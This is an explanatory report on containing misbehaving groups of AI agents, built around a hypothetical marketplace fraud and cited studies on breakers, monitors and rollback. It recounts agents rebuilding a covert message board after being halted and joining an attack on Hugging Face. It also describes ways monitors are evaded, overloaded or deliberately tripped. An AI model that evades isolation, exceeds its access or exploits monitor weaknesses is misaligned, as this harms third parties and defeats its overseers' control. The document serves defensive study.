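# Circuit breakers, rollback and quarantine for misbehaving AI agents

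## What circuit breakers, rollback and quarantine do to a group of agents

Circuit breakers, rollback and quarantine are meant to limit the damage when a group of AI agents starts to do harm. An agent is an AI model with software that lets it act through tools, accounts and messages, such as by placing an order, editing a codebase or writing to another agent. A circuit breaker slows or stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Quarantine cuts chosen agents off from the rest. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after an agent has changed it. Electricians, software engineers and stock exchanges used versions of these methods long before AI agents existed, mostly on things that do not read and act on each other's messages.

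An incident in July 2026 shows why that difference matters. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations built a message board, using credentials they legitimately held for a shared software repository. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The halt had stopped the agents that were running without removing whatever had led them to build a board.

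Several parties can intervene in what an agent does, and they are rarely the same organisation. The developer trains and serves the model. The operator deploys the agent and is responsible for it. The platform is the marketplace, cloud, registry or network where agents from several operators act. A payment rail, such as a card network, moves money. Each is a control point, a place in the chain from chip to payment where someone can slow, stop or reverse what agents do.

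### An invented marketplace

In a hypothetical marketplace, forty firms each run 25 buying agents, 1,000 in all. Each agent makes one $200 payment every ten minutes, for a total of $200,000. Then a false supplier notice with new bank details starts spreading from agent to agent. Any agent that accepts it sends its payments to a single new payee. Five agents have accepted the notice at the start, and the number doubles every ten minutes.

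In the first interval five agents divert $1,000, in the second ten agents divert $2,000, in the third twenty divert $4,000. After k intervals the loss is

$1,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1)) = $1,000 × (2^k − 1).

| Minutes | Agents following the notice | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $0 |
| 10 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 30 | 40 | $7,000 |
| 60 | 320 | $63,000 |
| 80 | 1,000 (all) | $255,000 |

Slightly more than half of the loss always falls in the most recent interval, so responding ten minutes later costs a little over twice as much. The formula stops applying at 80 minutes, when there are no agents left to convert and the loss grows by $200,000 an interval. A real outbreak would slow down before that, because more and more copies of the notice would reach agents that already had one. It could also start faster, because an agent could write to twenty others at once.

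### Five responses and what they repair

Throttling caps or slows what agents may do without stopping them. If the marketplace limited every agent to one payment every twenty minutes, diverted and legitimate money would both flow at half the rate. The notice would keep spreading as fast as before unless the cap also covered messages. Throttling doesn't repair any damage, but it gives people time to find out what is happening, and it does the least harm of the responses if it turns out to be a mistake.

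A halt stops agents, or one class of their actions, until someone permits them to resume. Halting all payments at 30 minutes would prevent 40 agents from diverting $8,000 in the next interval, but it would also delay $192,000 of legitimate purchases by the other 960. It would not recover the $7,000 already paid to the thief. More money may be lost after the order to stop, because every halt has a stop latency, the time between the order and the moment when no further action is possible. Designers also have to decide what happens when the control itself breaks. A fail-closed design then stops activity, which protects the money but causes an outage.

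Cancelling the actions that agents had already queued would have achieved almost nothing after a late alarm in the seven test workflows that Zhan and colleagues ran. Only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that a control could still prevent was in a queue. The other 75 were going to come from downstream work that had not yet run.

Quarantine cuts only selected agents off from other agents, tools and credentials, and keeps their state for study. In the marketplace, quarantining the right 40 agents at 30 minutes would stop the same $8,000 as a full halt without holding up any honest purchases, but it is difficult to know which 40 to quarantine.

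Zhan and colleagues compared ways to contain a bad output in a smart-home test. A planning agent issued a schedule with a corrupted entry, and an assistant that read it began sending wrong commands to a desk lamp. A separate automation agent, which never read the schedule, ran two other devices. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. With no response, 13 wrong lamp commands went through per run. Rejecting the planner's output at its source also let 13 through, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command stopped all the wrong commands but also blocked all ten of the automation agent's legitimate ones. Quarantining every agent that had read the bad schedule stopped every wrong command and kept all ten legitimate ones, though the assistant gave no correct answers afterwards.

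Those figures are averages over five runs, reported by the system's own designers. They also depend on two favorable assumptions, that the alarm identifies the agent at fault and that every message passes through software that records who read what. Forty competing firms on a marketplace have no such record unless someone requires them to keep one.

Rollback is the only one of the five responses that repairs past damage. It usually means returning the agent to a saved checkpoint and running a compensating action for each outside effect that has already occurred, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes both parts in its definition. A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier action that can't be erased. However, rollback doesn't remove the cause. If the false notice is still in a shared inbox, an agent restored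 to its state of an hour ago will read it again.

A staged shutdown stops a group of agents in a planned order instead of all at once. The marketplace might first stop payments to new payees, then messages between agents, then all remaining payments once open orders have cleared. This limits the damage from the shutdown itself, such as leaving a seller unpaid for goods already shipped. But it takes longer, and in this case each extra ten minutes of unchecked spread doubles the losses.

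### Where the circuit breaker comes from

An electrical breaker opens a circuit when too much current flows, which keeps the wiring from catching fire. Someone then has to reset it by hand. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the software version, which protects against a different kind of overload. When a program calls a service on another machine and the service hangs, the program waits. If many programs wait, they use up memory and connections that other parts of the system need, and one slow service brings down several healthy ones.

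The software breaker sits between caller and service and counts failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, describes three states. While the breaker is closed, calls pass through, as current does through a closed circuit. If failures exceed a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and starts a timer, and every call fails immediately without reaching the service. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of trial calls through. If they all succeed, it closes; if any fails, it reopens and restarts the timer. An administrator can also open or close it manually. Fowler identifies the automatic trial calls as the main difference from a household electrical breaker, and suggests different thresholds for different faults, such as ten time-outs but only three failed connections.

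Much of this applies to agents, but two parts work less well. A conventional breaker counts failures, and the diverted payments in the marketplace all succeed, so a breaker monitoring the payment service would record no fault while the loss climbed to $255,000. A breaker for agents therefore has to measure something other than failure, which is harder. The half-open test is also less informative. A successful trial call is good evidence that a crashed service is back, but five released agents behaving well for ten minutes is weak evidence that the notice is gone from the memory of the other 995.

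Microsoft also warns against putting one breaker in front of several independent providers, because a fault in one provider then blocks access to the others. A single switch for 40 firms' agents has the same flaw.

The other model was the stock exchange trading halt, which pauses a whole market when prices fall too far too fast. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to AI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They worry that very general capabilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents trading services with one another, where safeguards on any one model would miss them. Among many other controls, they propose building breakers into such markets. Signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents would trigger tiered responses, from limits on particular agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only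 after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. To interrupt an agent properly, overseers would also have to track all the work it had handed to other agents, which software breakers never required. The proposal is a design and doesn't specify the thresholds.

### Why a group is harder to stop than one agent

Agents can spread errors through their messages, and they are poor at rejecting them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports on errors injected into teams of agents built with several common frameworks. With LangChain, which passed work along a chain in this test, the false claim succeeded in at most 3.3% of baseline trials. When the attackers presented the same sort of claim as a compliance matter, success rose to between 85% and 97%, and when they presented it as a security scare, it reached 100%. These rates are for deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence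 of how often agents mislead each other by accident. But a notice that a supplier's bank details have changed is the sort of official-sounding message that succeeded in these tests.

In April 2013 a hijacked news account posted a false tweet, and trading programs acted on it before anyone had checked it, erasing $136 billion in minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). The same paper models the spread from agent to agent as a branching process, in which each compromised agent compromises some number of others. An outbreak can keep growing if that number averages more than one and dies out if it averages less, so defenders don't have to prevent every transmission. In the marketplace, each agent converts one other every ten minutes while it runs, so a quarantine that caught agents, on average, before they had converted anyone else would shrink the outbreak even if it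 missed some.

Ten minutes is also a leisurely pace. In the smart-home test the first preventable wrong command came 7.6 seconds after the alarm.

A second difference is that agents tend to fail together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, notes that an organisation can start many agents from one specification, and any flaw in it then recurs in every copy. Human staff are more varied. Even different models often make the same mistakes. The study cites an evaluation of over 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If all 40 firms built their agents on one developer's model, asking a second agent to check the notice would add little. The first five victims would not be unusually susceptible, and the other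 995 would probably fall for the same text.

Then there is the question of who can act. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Under singular governance one organisation governs every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims pipeline, and can stop all of them.
- Under federated governance several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and each can stop only its own.
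- In open environments agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any common rules are ones that participants have chosen to adopt.

A firm can leave the first tier without noticing. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends their own agent, the firm now controls only part of the system.

The invented marketplace is federated, so each firm can switch off only its own 25 agents, 2.5% of the total. If the first five victims belong to five different firms, each firm sees one odd payee and can't tell that there is an outbreak. The marketplace's operator can see the outbreak and suspend accounts, but it has no access to messages that agents exchange elsewhere. Agents in general have no equivalent operator. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, compares a universal off switch to shutting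 down the internet globally and calls it "near impossible to implement today".

### Which actions anyone can undo

How much a late response can recover depends mostly on what the agents have already done. Their actions fall into three kinds. An erasable action can be undone exactly, as when an agent creates a file that can then be deleted. A compensable action can't be undone, but a further action can make up for it with some loss, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket and pays the fee. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, can be neither undone nor compensated for.

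*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses this division, adds a class for actions that change nothing, such as reading, and traces the division to the saga pattern, a 1987 database technique that pairs the steps of a long transaction with compensating steps. Its main claim is that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action and not on the agent. A cleverer planner still cannot unsend an email or recall a settled payment. The claim follows almost directly from the definitions, and if it is right, the only way to make agents easier to correct is to change their tools, by adding a cancel function or by moving the irreversible step to the end of the job.

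The definitions don't fully settle which kind an action belongs to. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the message, because the readers have already read it. The second view is safer for anything confidential, but the first seems adequate for a wrong meeting time.

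Waghmare and Sufi also define "restore" more strictly. They count a restoration as exact only if there is a full record of the earlier state, some party can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They applied a five-class scale to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. The labels are drafts. When Sufi re-rated a sample while seeing an AI system's suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest were less reversible. A count of tools is also a poor measure of harm, because a buying agent may have a dozen tools for reading and one for paying.

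A payment can pass through all three kinds over time. The buyer can cancel it during a hold period, a delay before the transaction becomes final. After that, the payee can still refund it, but there is nothing left to refund once a thief has emptied the account. So the $63,000 lost after an hour might be wholly recoverable or wholly gone, depending on rules written long before the notice arrived.

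Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue for writing such rules with agents in mind. They propose rollback infrastructure, which means mechanisms for voiding or undoing an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. Banks that void fraudulent transactions already have some of it. They see three uses. A user could reverse what a malfunctioning or hijacked agent did. The administrators of a message channel could unsend a text that was spreading from agent to agent, which in the marketplace would mean removing the false notice from every inbox. And two parties could agree that a deal is void if a neutral monitor finds that one agent had manipulated the other. They concede that physical harm can't be undone, and that easy reversal might make developers and users less careful.

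Rollback is rare for effects outside the agent's own software. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes between rolling back a stored fact, a half-finished task and an outside effect such as a payment, and finds the last the rarest. Part of the reason is that nobody can later list the actions that false information caused unless the system recorded, at the time of each action, which piece of information prompted it.

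Chan and colleagues suggest that rollback is worth building even if few others adopt it, unlike a communication protocol, which is useless if only one party uses it. This is surely true for files and databases that an operator controls, but it is doubtful for the diverted payments, because by the time anyone tries to roll them back, the money is in an account at another bank.

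## Setting the conditions that trip a breaker

A breaker's trip condition combines a measurement with a threshold, such as 20 payments to one new payee within ten minutes. The sooner the breaker trips, the less money anyone has to recover afterwards. Designers have to choose both the measurement and the threshold before anything has gone wrong. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends agreeing in advance on indicators, criteria and severity scores, and holding drills. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

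How strict the condition should be depends on what the agent can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three factors: the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible they are, and how much the agent's design allows it to do, for instance through lasting memory or a free choice of tools. By this standard, an agent that drafts web pages needs little monitoring, while one that makes purchases needs a lot because the framework classes financial transactions as irreversible.

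### Signals from one agent

An agent's software can log every call the agent makes, what it spends and which calls fail, so limits on these add very little overhead. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns the logs of a three-agent team into live signals of loops, budget pressure, steps that yield little new information, and unstable tools. The lead agent can use these signals to redirect or halt redundant work in progress. Even a crude limit helps with a stuck agent. For *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) deliberately trapped agents in loops. A circuit breaker ended all five runs at 10 steps, whereas earlier runs had gone on for 30.

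None of these signals would change in the marketplace, where a deceived agent's payments differ only in the account number. Dubey found that a wrong value of a plausible kind can't be detected from an agent's logs, and that a monitor needs an outside reference to compare it with. Here that would be the bank details the supplier originally registered. A mismatch would be a reason to hold the payment and ask about it, but not proof of fraud, because suppliers do change banks.

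### Signals from the whole population

The marketplace's operator can also measure how payments from all 1,000 agents spread across payees. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that monitoring each agent separately would miss such patterns.

The obvious sign of the false notice is a concentration of payments to one payee. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, suggests tracking concentration across agent payments by market segment and time window. It also suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, correlations in their behaviour and early signs of stress in the payment system. It does not specify what level of concentration would be dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues would watch for a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking over a shared resource, and a jump in the rate at which agents create new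 tools.

Correlated switching, in which many agents change supplier or strategy at about the same time, is harder to interpret. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) models several possible causes: agents may run on similar models and data, respond to the same signals on the same timescale, or depend on the same vendors. Any of these can produce innocent switching. If a supplier cuts its price, several hundred agents built on one model might move to it within minutes, for good reason. A useful trip condition would therefore count only the switches that no public price change explains. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also proposes screening for unusually steady prices and bids, which may mean that agents are colluding, and responding with rate limits or a human review.

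A canary is a decoy that honest activity should never disturb. The marketplace could run 50 of its 1,000 agents as canaries, with simulated orders and a supplier list that never changes, so a canary's attempt to pay a new account would be strong evidence of trouble. If the notice reached agents at random, the first five victims would have a 23% chance of including at least one canary. The chance that a canary had tried to pay the thief would rise to 64% by minute 30 and 87% by minute 40. Canaries therefore don't detect an attack especially quickly, but they should cause very few false alarms.

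### Fixed limits and statistical detectors

A fixed limit is a number somebody chose, such as $300 per order. A statistical anomaly detector instead learns from past records what normal activity looks like, and raises an alarm when new activity differs too much from it. The operator doesn't have to guess a limit for every quantity, and the detector can catch faults that nobody thought of.

The main weakness of comparing an agent with its own recent behavior is slow drift. Suppose a buying agent starts to overpay, and its average order rises from $200 by 1% a day. A detector that compares each day with the previous week measures an average order about 4% above normal every day, which is too little to trigger an alarm. After 70 days the average order has doubled. A fixed limit of $300 would have tripped the breaker on day 41.

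One partial remedy is to add up small deviations instead of judging each one alone. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which comes from industrial inspection in the 1950s, does this with a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the distance of the latest reading above normal, in standard deviations, and κ is an allowance for ordinary noise. If readings settle one standard deviation above normal and κ is 0.5, the score grows by about 0.5 per check and passes a limit of 5 after roughly ten checks. A detector that trips only on a single reading three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 checks on average, assuming normally distributed readings.

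CUSUM only works if each step deviates at least a little. Dubey built it into a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step and adds up its prediction errors. Dubey validated a series of such monitors on 2,823 agent runs. The main monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five sets of runs that contained them. But the monitors that relied on step-by-step prediction errors all missed slow goal changes, because each step followed predictably from the one before and left almost no error to add up.

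Operators also have to recalibrate these monitors for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running one model and moved it to agents running another, it did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones, and it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. It worked well again after being recalibrated on the new agents. A firm that switches models would therefore have to collect a new set of healthy runs before it could trust its monitor.

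The same study compared the monitor with fixed checks, which recomputed an agent's stated total from the data it had received and confirmed that it had made every required call. The checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of those runs (17%). Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the same runs, which gave them an advantage, but on 120 later runs they still caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. The study is one author's work on fairly simple tasks, mostly with small models, but it suggests starting with fixed checks wherever someone can state in advance what a correct result looks like, and using statistical detectors for the rest.

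Another weakness of fixed limits is that anyone who learns the limit can stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, for example by slowing a burst of transactions, and they recommend trigger conditions that change over time and that participants can't discover. The marketplace could draw its threshold at random from a range each interval, but then honest firms couldn't plan a large purchase to avoid a halt.

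### False alarms and the choice of threshold

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still overwhelm the staff. If the marketplace checks all 1,000 agents every ten minutes, it makes 144,000 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, that gives

1,000 × 144 × 0.001 = 144 false alarms a day,

or one every ten minutes. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the marketplace needs three people working on false alarms at all hours. They would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking, and the first real one would arrive among hundreds of false ones. Reid and colleagues count oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the characteristic failures of multi-agent systems.

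The platform could instead act only when several agents set off alarms in the same interval. With an average of one false alarm per interval, seven or more would coincide by chance about once in twelve weeks. If the monitor detected half of the deceived agents, a threshold of seven would trip the breaker at minute 30 of the outbreak. The twelve-week figure assumes that false alarms are independent. Agents built on the same model are likely to produce them together, for instance after an update changes how they all behave, so false trips would happen more often.

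Checking the population as a whole also reduces the number of checks. Testing the entire marketplace once every ten minutes, with the same 0.1% rate, would give a false alarm about once a week. But each false alarm may then affect the whole marketplace.

For the false notice, the simplest population rule trips the breaker when one new payee receives at least a set share of the 1,000 payments in an interval. The table applies to a platform that counts payments at the end of each interval.

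| Share going to one new payee | Payments needed | Breaker trips at | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Minute 20 | $3,000 |
| 2% | 20 | Minute 30 | $7,000 |
| 5% | 50 | Minute 50 | $31,000 |
| 10% | 100 | Minute 60 | $63,000 |

Raising the threshold from 2% to 5% more than quadruples the loss, partly because the platform counts payments in fixed ten-minute intervals. In the fourth interval the thief receives 40 payments, just under the 5% threshold, and the platform then waits ten more minutes before counting again. If payments arrived evenly, a rolling count of the last ten minutes would trip the 5% breaker after about 42 minutes, with $19,000 lost.

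Honest buyers can easily trip a 2% breaker, which is the argument for 5%. A firm that sends all 25 of its agents to a new supplier makes 2.5% of the marketplace's payments by itself, and two firms would have to do this at once to reach 5%. The platform could avoid most of this problem by counting firms instead of payments. If the first five victims belong to five different firms, a rule that trips when five firms start paying the same new account in one interval would act at minute 10, after a loss of $1,000. It would act later if the victims all worked for one firm, so the platform would want to use both the firm rule and the payment rule.

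A rule about a single payee also misses a thief with several accounts. If the thief split the victims evenly among ten accounts, none would reach 2% until minute 70, when the loss would be $127,000. The platform can also limit the total share that goes to accounts it has never seen before, but that limit needs to be higher because the total includes honest new suppliers.

### How early monitors detect failures

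In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a monitor can spot a mistake while a team of agents is still working. They collected about 2,300 runs on maths, coding and general research tasks. In each failed run they marked the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction would have turned failure into success. They had inserted some of these errors themselves and identified the others by agreement among several language models. An auditing model then read each run and, after each step, had to either let the run continue or raise an alarm and name the faulty step.

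On runs held back from training, their own small auditor identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model they tried, scored 54.0% and 43.2% on the same measures. Most of the other commercial models were cheaper versions, so a current flagship model might do better. The small auditor also did much worse on general research tasks than on maths and coding, and buying agents have more in common with the research tasks.

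A false-alarm rate of 2.4% would be too high for the marketplace. If each purchase counted as one run, 144,000 purchases a day would produce about 3,460 false alarms.

Auditing every step with a language model is slow and expensive, and *LumiMAS* (2025) criticises existing monitors for this and for analysing each agent separately. Cheaper monitors often don't have enough time to detect a failure. Dubey ran the statistical monitor on the runs that Zhang and colleagues had collected. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of the failures. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the error, and the monitor detected none of these. Where at least nine steps remained, it detected 51%. A statistical monitor needs several bad steps to build up evidence, so it may not stop a payment agent that can do damage in one step.

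Monitoring also misses some deliberate misbehaviour. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic reported that its monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. Of 40 simulated attacks, it reported detecting 8 in all ten trials and 20 in none.

A monitor that catches half of attacks may not be enough for an outbreak. Five deceived agents would all escape it only 3% of the time (0.5⁵) if detections were independent, but Anthropic's results suggest they aren't, because many attacks were detected either always or never. Five agents making the same mistake for the same reason would probably all set off the alarm or all escape it.

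### Who confirms an alarm

The most important choice in handling an alarm is what happens while someone decides whether it is real. OpenAI changed its rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools have up to 30 minutes after detecting something to alert staff, before the responders' 30 minutes begin.

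The tools read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task. As Fortune notes, research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's actual goals.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested it after the event, once it had used its investigation to improve the monitors on this kind of behaviour. The monitors would probably do worse on something new. Better monitors alone would also not have been enough, because OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about it.

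A thirty-minute human response is far too slow for the marketplace. If the 2% breaker only paged someone at minute 30 and that person took the full half-hour to respond, the loss would grow from $7,000 to $63,000. If the page also went out half an hour later, the loss would reach $455,000. So the breaker should hold suspicious payments immediately and let people investigate afterwards. If the alarm is false, the new supplier gets its money half an hour late. Asking first makes more sense for responses that would do serious harm if mistaken, such as halting all 1,000 agents. OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

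A second AI model could check alarms and help sort them by urgency, but it shouldn't have the power to cancel them. In Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. If those rates carried over, it would cut the 144 daily false alarms to about seven, but it would also dismiss nearly half of the real alarms. It was worst at noticing corrupted information in what an agent had read, detecting only 18% of cases, and the false notice is a problem of that kind.

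In this case the supplier is better placed to confirm the alarm than the marketplace or any of the forty firms, since it knows whether it has changed banks. Someone should call it on a number that was on file before the notice arrived, because the notice may include a false number too.

### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor that has crashed looks much like one that has nothing to report. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a signal the monitor sends at regular intervals, and its absence is treated as an alarm. The marketplace could also feed the monitor a fake diverted payment every day and check that the alarm goes off. NIST, NSA and CISA treat validating and securing monitors as a key practice, separate from the monitoring.

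If the monitor fails, a fail-closed marketplace would hold up $200,000 of purchases every ten minutes until someone repaired the monitor. The marketplace could hold up fewer purchases by failing closed only for payments to new payees, which are few on a normal day and carry most of the risk.

Attackers can cause such failures deliberately. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that overloading a safety monitor shared by several agents can leave the other agents without service, or without protection if the system lets actions through when the monitor runs out of resources. This is a reason to limit the time and computing power any one check can use.

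### Tripping a breaker on purpose

Failing closed, however, gives an attacker a way to stop the whole marketplace. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated an early version of this problem, in which attackers exploited false positives in a language model's safety filter to block legitimate users' requests. It recommended that developers test safeguards for false positives as well as missed attacks.

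Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested an attack on simulated household robots controlled by four different models. The attacker could only add short phrases, which sounded like safety warnings, to what the robot heard. This stopped the robot in 10% to 98% of trials, depending on the model and the setting. Steinberg and Gal then tried instructions telling the model to be more sceptical of what it heard. Every instruction that reduced the attack's success also made the robot less responsive to real hazards, since a false warning and a true one can contain the same words.

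Two different warnings also worked two to four times as well as the same warning repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence. If a breaker waits for several signals to agree, their agreement is weak evidence when one attacker can produce all of them.

Separating the channels helped more. When the operator's instructions reached the robot as trusted text and only background speech came through the microphone, single phrases stopped it in 2% to 4% of trials, compared with 5% to 14% when both came in as audio. For the marketplace, this suggests that a breaker should rely on the platform's own payment records and never on agents' messages that something is wrong, though such messages could still prompt a person to check.

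Payment records are harder to fake, but a firm with 25 agents could still trip the 2% breaker by having 20 of them pay a new account that it secretly owns. The $4,000 would end up in its own account, so if the breaker halted the whole marketplace, the firm could disrupt 39 competitors at almost no cost. Counting firms instead of payments would force the attacker to recruit accomplices, and requiring a verified owner for every account would make the culprit easier to find. A simpler defence is for the breaker to hold only the payments to the suspicious account, so that the attacker freezes only its own money.

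## Slowing or pausing a whole population of agents

Holding payments to one suspicious account protects that money but doesn't stop the agents from passing on the false notice. To slow its spread, the marketplace has to restrict all 1,000 agents, including the large majority that have done nothing wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a tiered response. Steps short of pausing all non-essential activity would be local, such as raising the cost of transactions or limiting how often unusually fast agents, or all agents in one sub-market, can act. If a network of agents were rapidly gaining new abilities, overseers would also switch off risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

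Trying the milder steps first is reasonable, but they address different problems. If a marketplace starts with the wrong one, the outbreak could double several times before the marketplace tries another.

### Fees, rate limits, spending caps and delays

Higher fees discourage agents whose owners care about the bill. When an action costs almost nothing, an agent can negotiate by brute force or probe a system thousands of times. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making this expensive with a very small tax on each interaction, an idea they took from proposed taxes on financial transactions, though they concede that it has risks. A flat fee would barely slow the false notice, because the deceived firms would pay it, not the thief. Their proposal to charge agents for adding data to a shared database fits better, because the charge would be much higher if the data were, say, 95% redundant. A similar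 fee on messages would make the hundredth copy of the notice far more expensive than the first, but it would also penalise a supplier that told every customer about a real price change.

A rate limit restricts agents whatever they can afford. The usual method is a token bucket, which has two parameters, a capacity b and a refill rate r. Each agent has a bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Every message uses one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In any period of t minutes, an agent can therefore send at most

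b + r × t

messages. With b = 5 and r = 0.5, a buying agent could ask five suppliers for quotes at once and then send one message every two minutes, for a maximum of 35 in an hour.

The refill rate sets the long-run pace, but the spread of a fast outbreak depends mainly on the bucket's capacity, b. Suppose b is 20 and every message convinces its reader. Five deceived agents with full buckets could convert 100 others at once. Those 100 could then send 2,000 messages, enough to reach everyone else, before the refill rate made any difference. So a limit meant to contain an outbreak needs a small bucket or has to count different recipients instead of messages. Limiting only unusually fast agents would miss the deceived ones, which pay at the normal rate.

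A spending cap limits money instead of actions. The marketplace could let each firm send at most $1,000 a day to payees it has never paid before. Together, the forty firms could then lose at most $40,000 a day to new accounts even if nobody detected the notice, compared with $255,000 in 80 minutes without the cap. However, a firm with a real new supplier would reach the cap after five orders and need someone to raise it.

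Caps work only if the payment software enforces them, because an agent that has accepted false information may also find reasons to disregard an instruction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* audited the released code of seven trading-agent designs and found that none enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. In one, the only stop-loss value was a field the model filled in as part of its own report.

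A compulsory delay puts time between a decision and the action that follows. Banks do this with hold periods for payments, and a platform could do the same with messages to give itself time to inspect each one and delete it before anyone read it.

### How much time a throttle buys

At minute 30, 40 agents are following the notice. Suppose the marketplace then halves the rate at which all agents can send messages, and the spread is proportional to the number of messages. The number of deceived agents now doubles every twenty minutes instead of every ten, so at minute 60 there are

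40 × 2^(30/20) ≈ 113

deceived agents instead of 320. This treats the spread as continuous. If it happened in strict ten-minute rounds, with every two deceived agents converting one other per round, there would be 135.

The table compares this with delaying every message by ten minutes, without deleting any. Payments continue at the normal rate in each case.

| Measure from minute 30 | Deceived at minute 60 | Loss by minute 60 | Deceived at minute 90 |
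|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | $63,000 | 1,000 (all) |
| Half the message rate | 113 | $42,000 | 320 |
| Ten-minute delay on every message | 120 | $39,000 | 520 |

The delay saves slightly more money at first, because nobody new receives the notice for ten minutes. It does worse later because the agents still send as many messages as before.

Slowing or pausing agents can make quarantine work when it would otherwise fail, though neither ends the outbreak on its own. Suppose staff take an average of 15 minutes to find and isolate a deceived agent. If the agent converts an average of 1.5 others in that time at the normal message rate, the outbreak keeps growing. Halving the message rate reduces that average to 0.75, so the outbreak dies out.

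The estimate of 113 depends on the assumption that halving messages halves the spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks contagion into communication and adoption. An agent has to receive unsafe content and then act on it, so the rate depends on how connected the agents are and how well they resist. A throttle changes only communication. If most agents receive several copies of the notice and believe the first, removing half the copies would make little difference. If an agent needs to hear the same claim from two senders, halving the messages could reduce the spread by much more than half. The throttle also covers only the marketplace's own channels, and the forty firms' agents may have email.

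If throttling isn't enough, the next step is to pause the whole population. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity but don't say how to identify it. The agents can't decide this themselves, because an agent deceived into paying a thief would label the payment as an ordinary bill due today.

### Trading halts on stock exchanges

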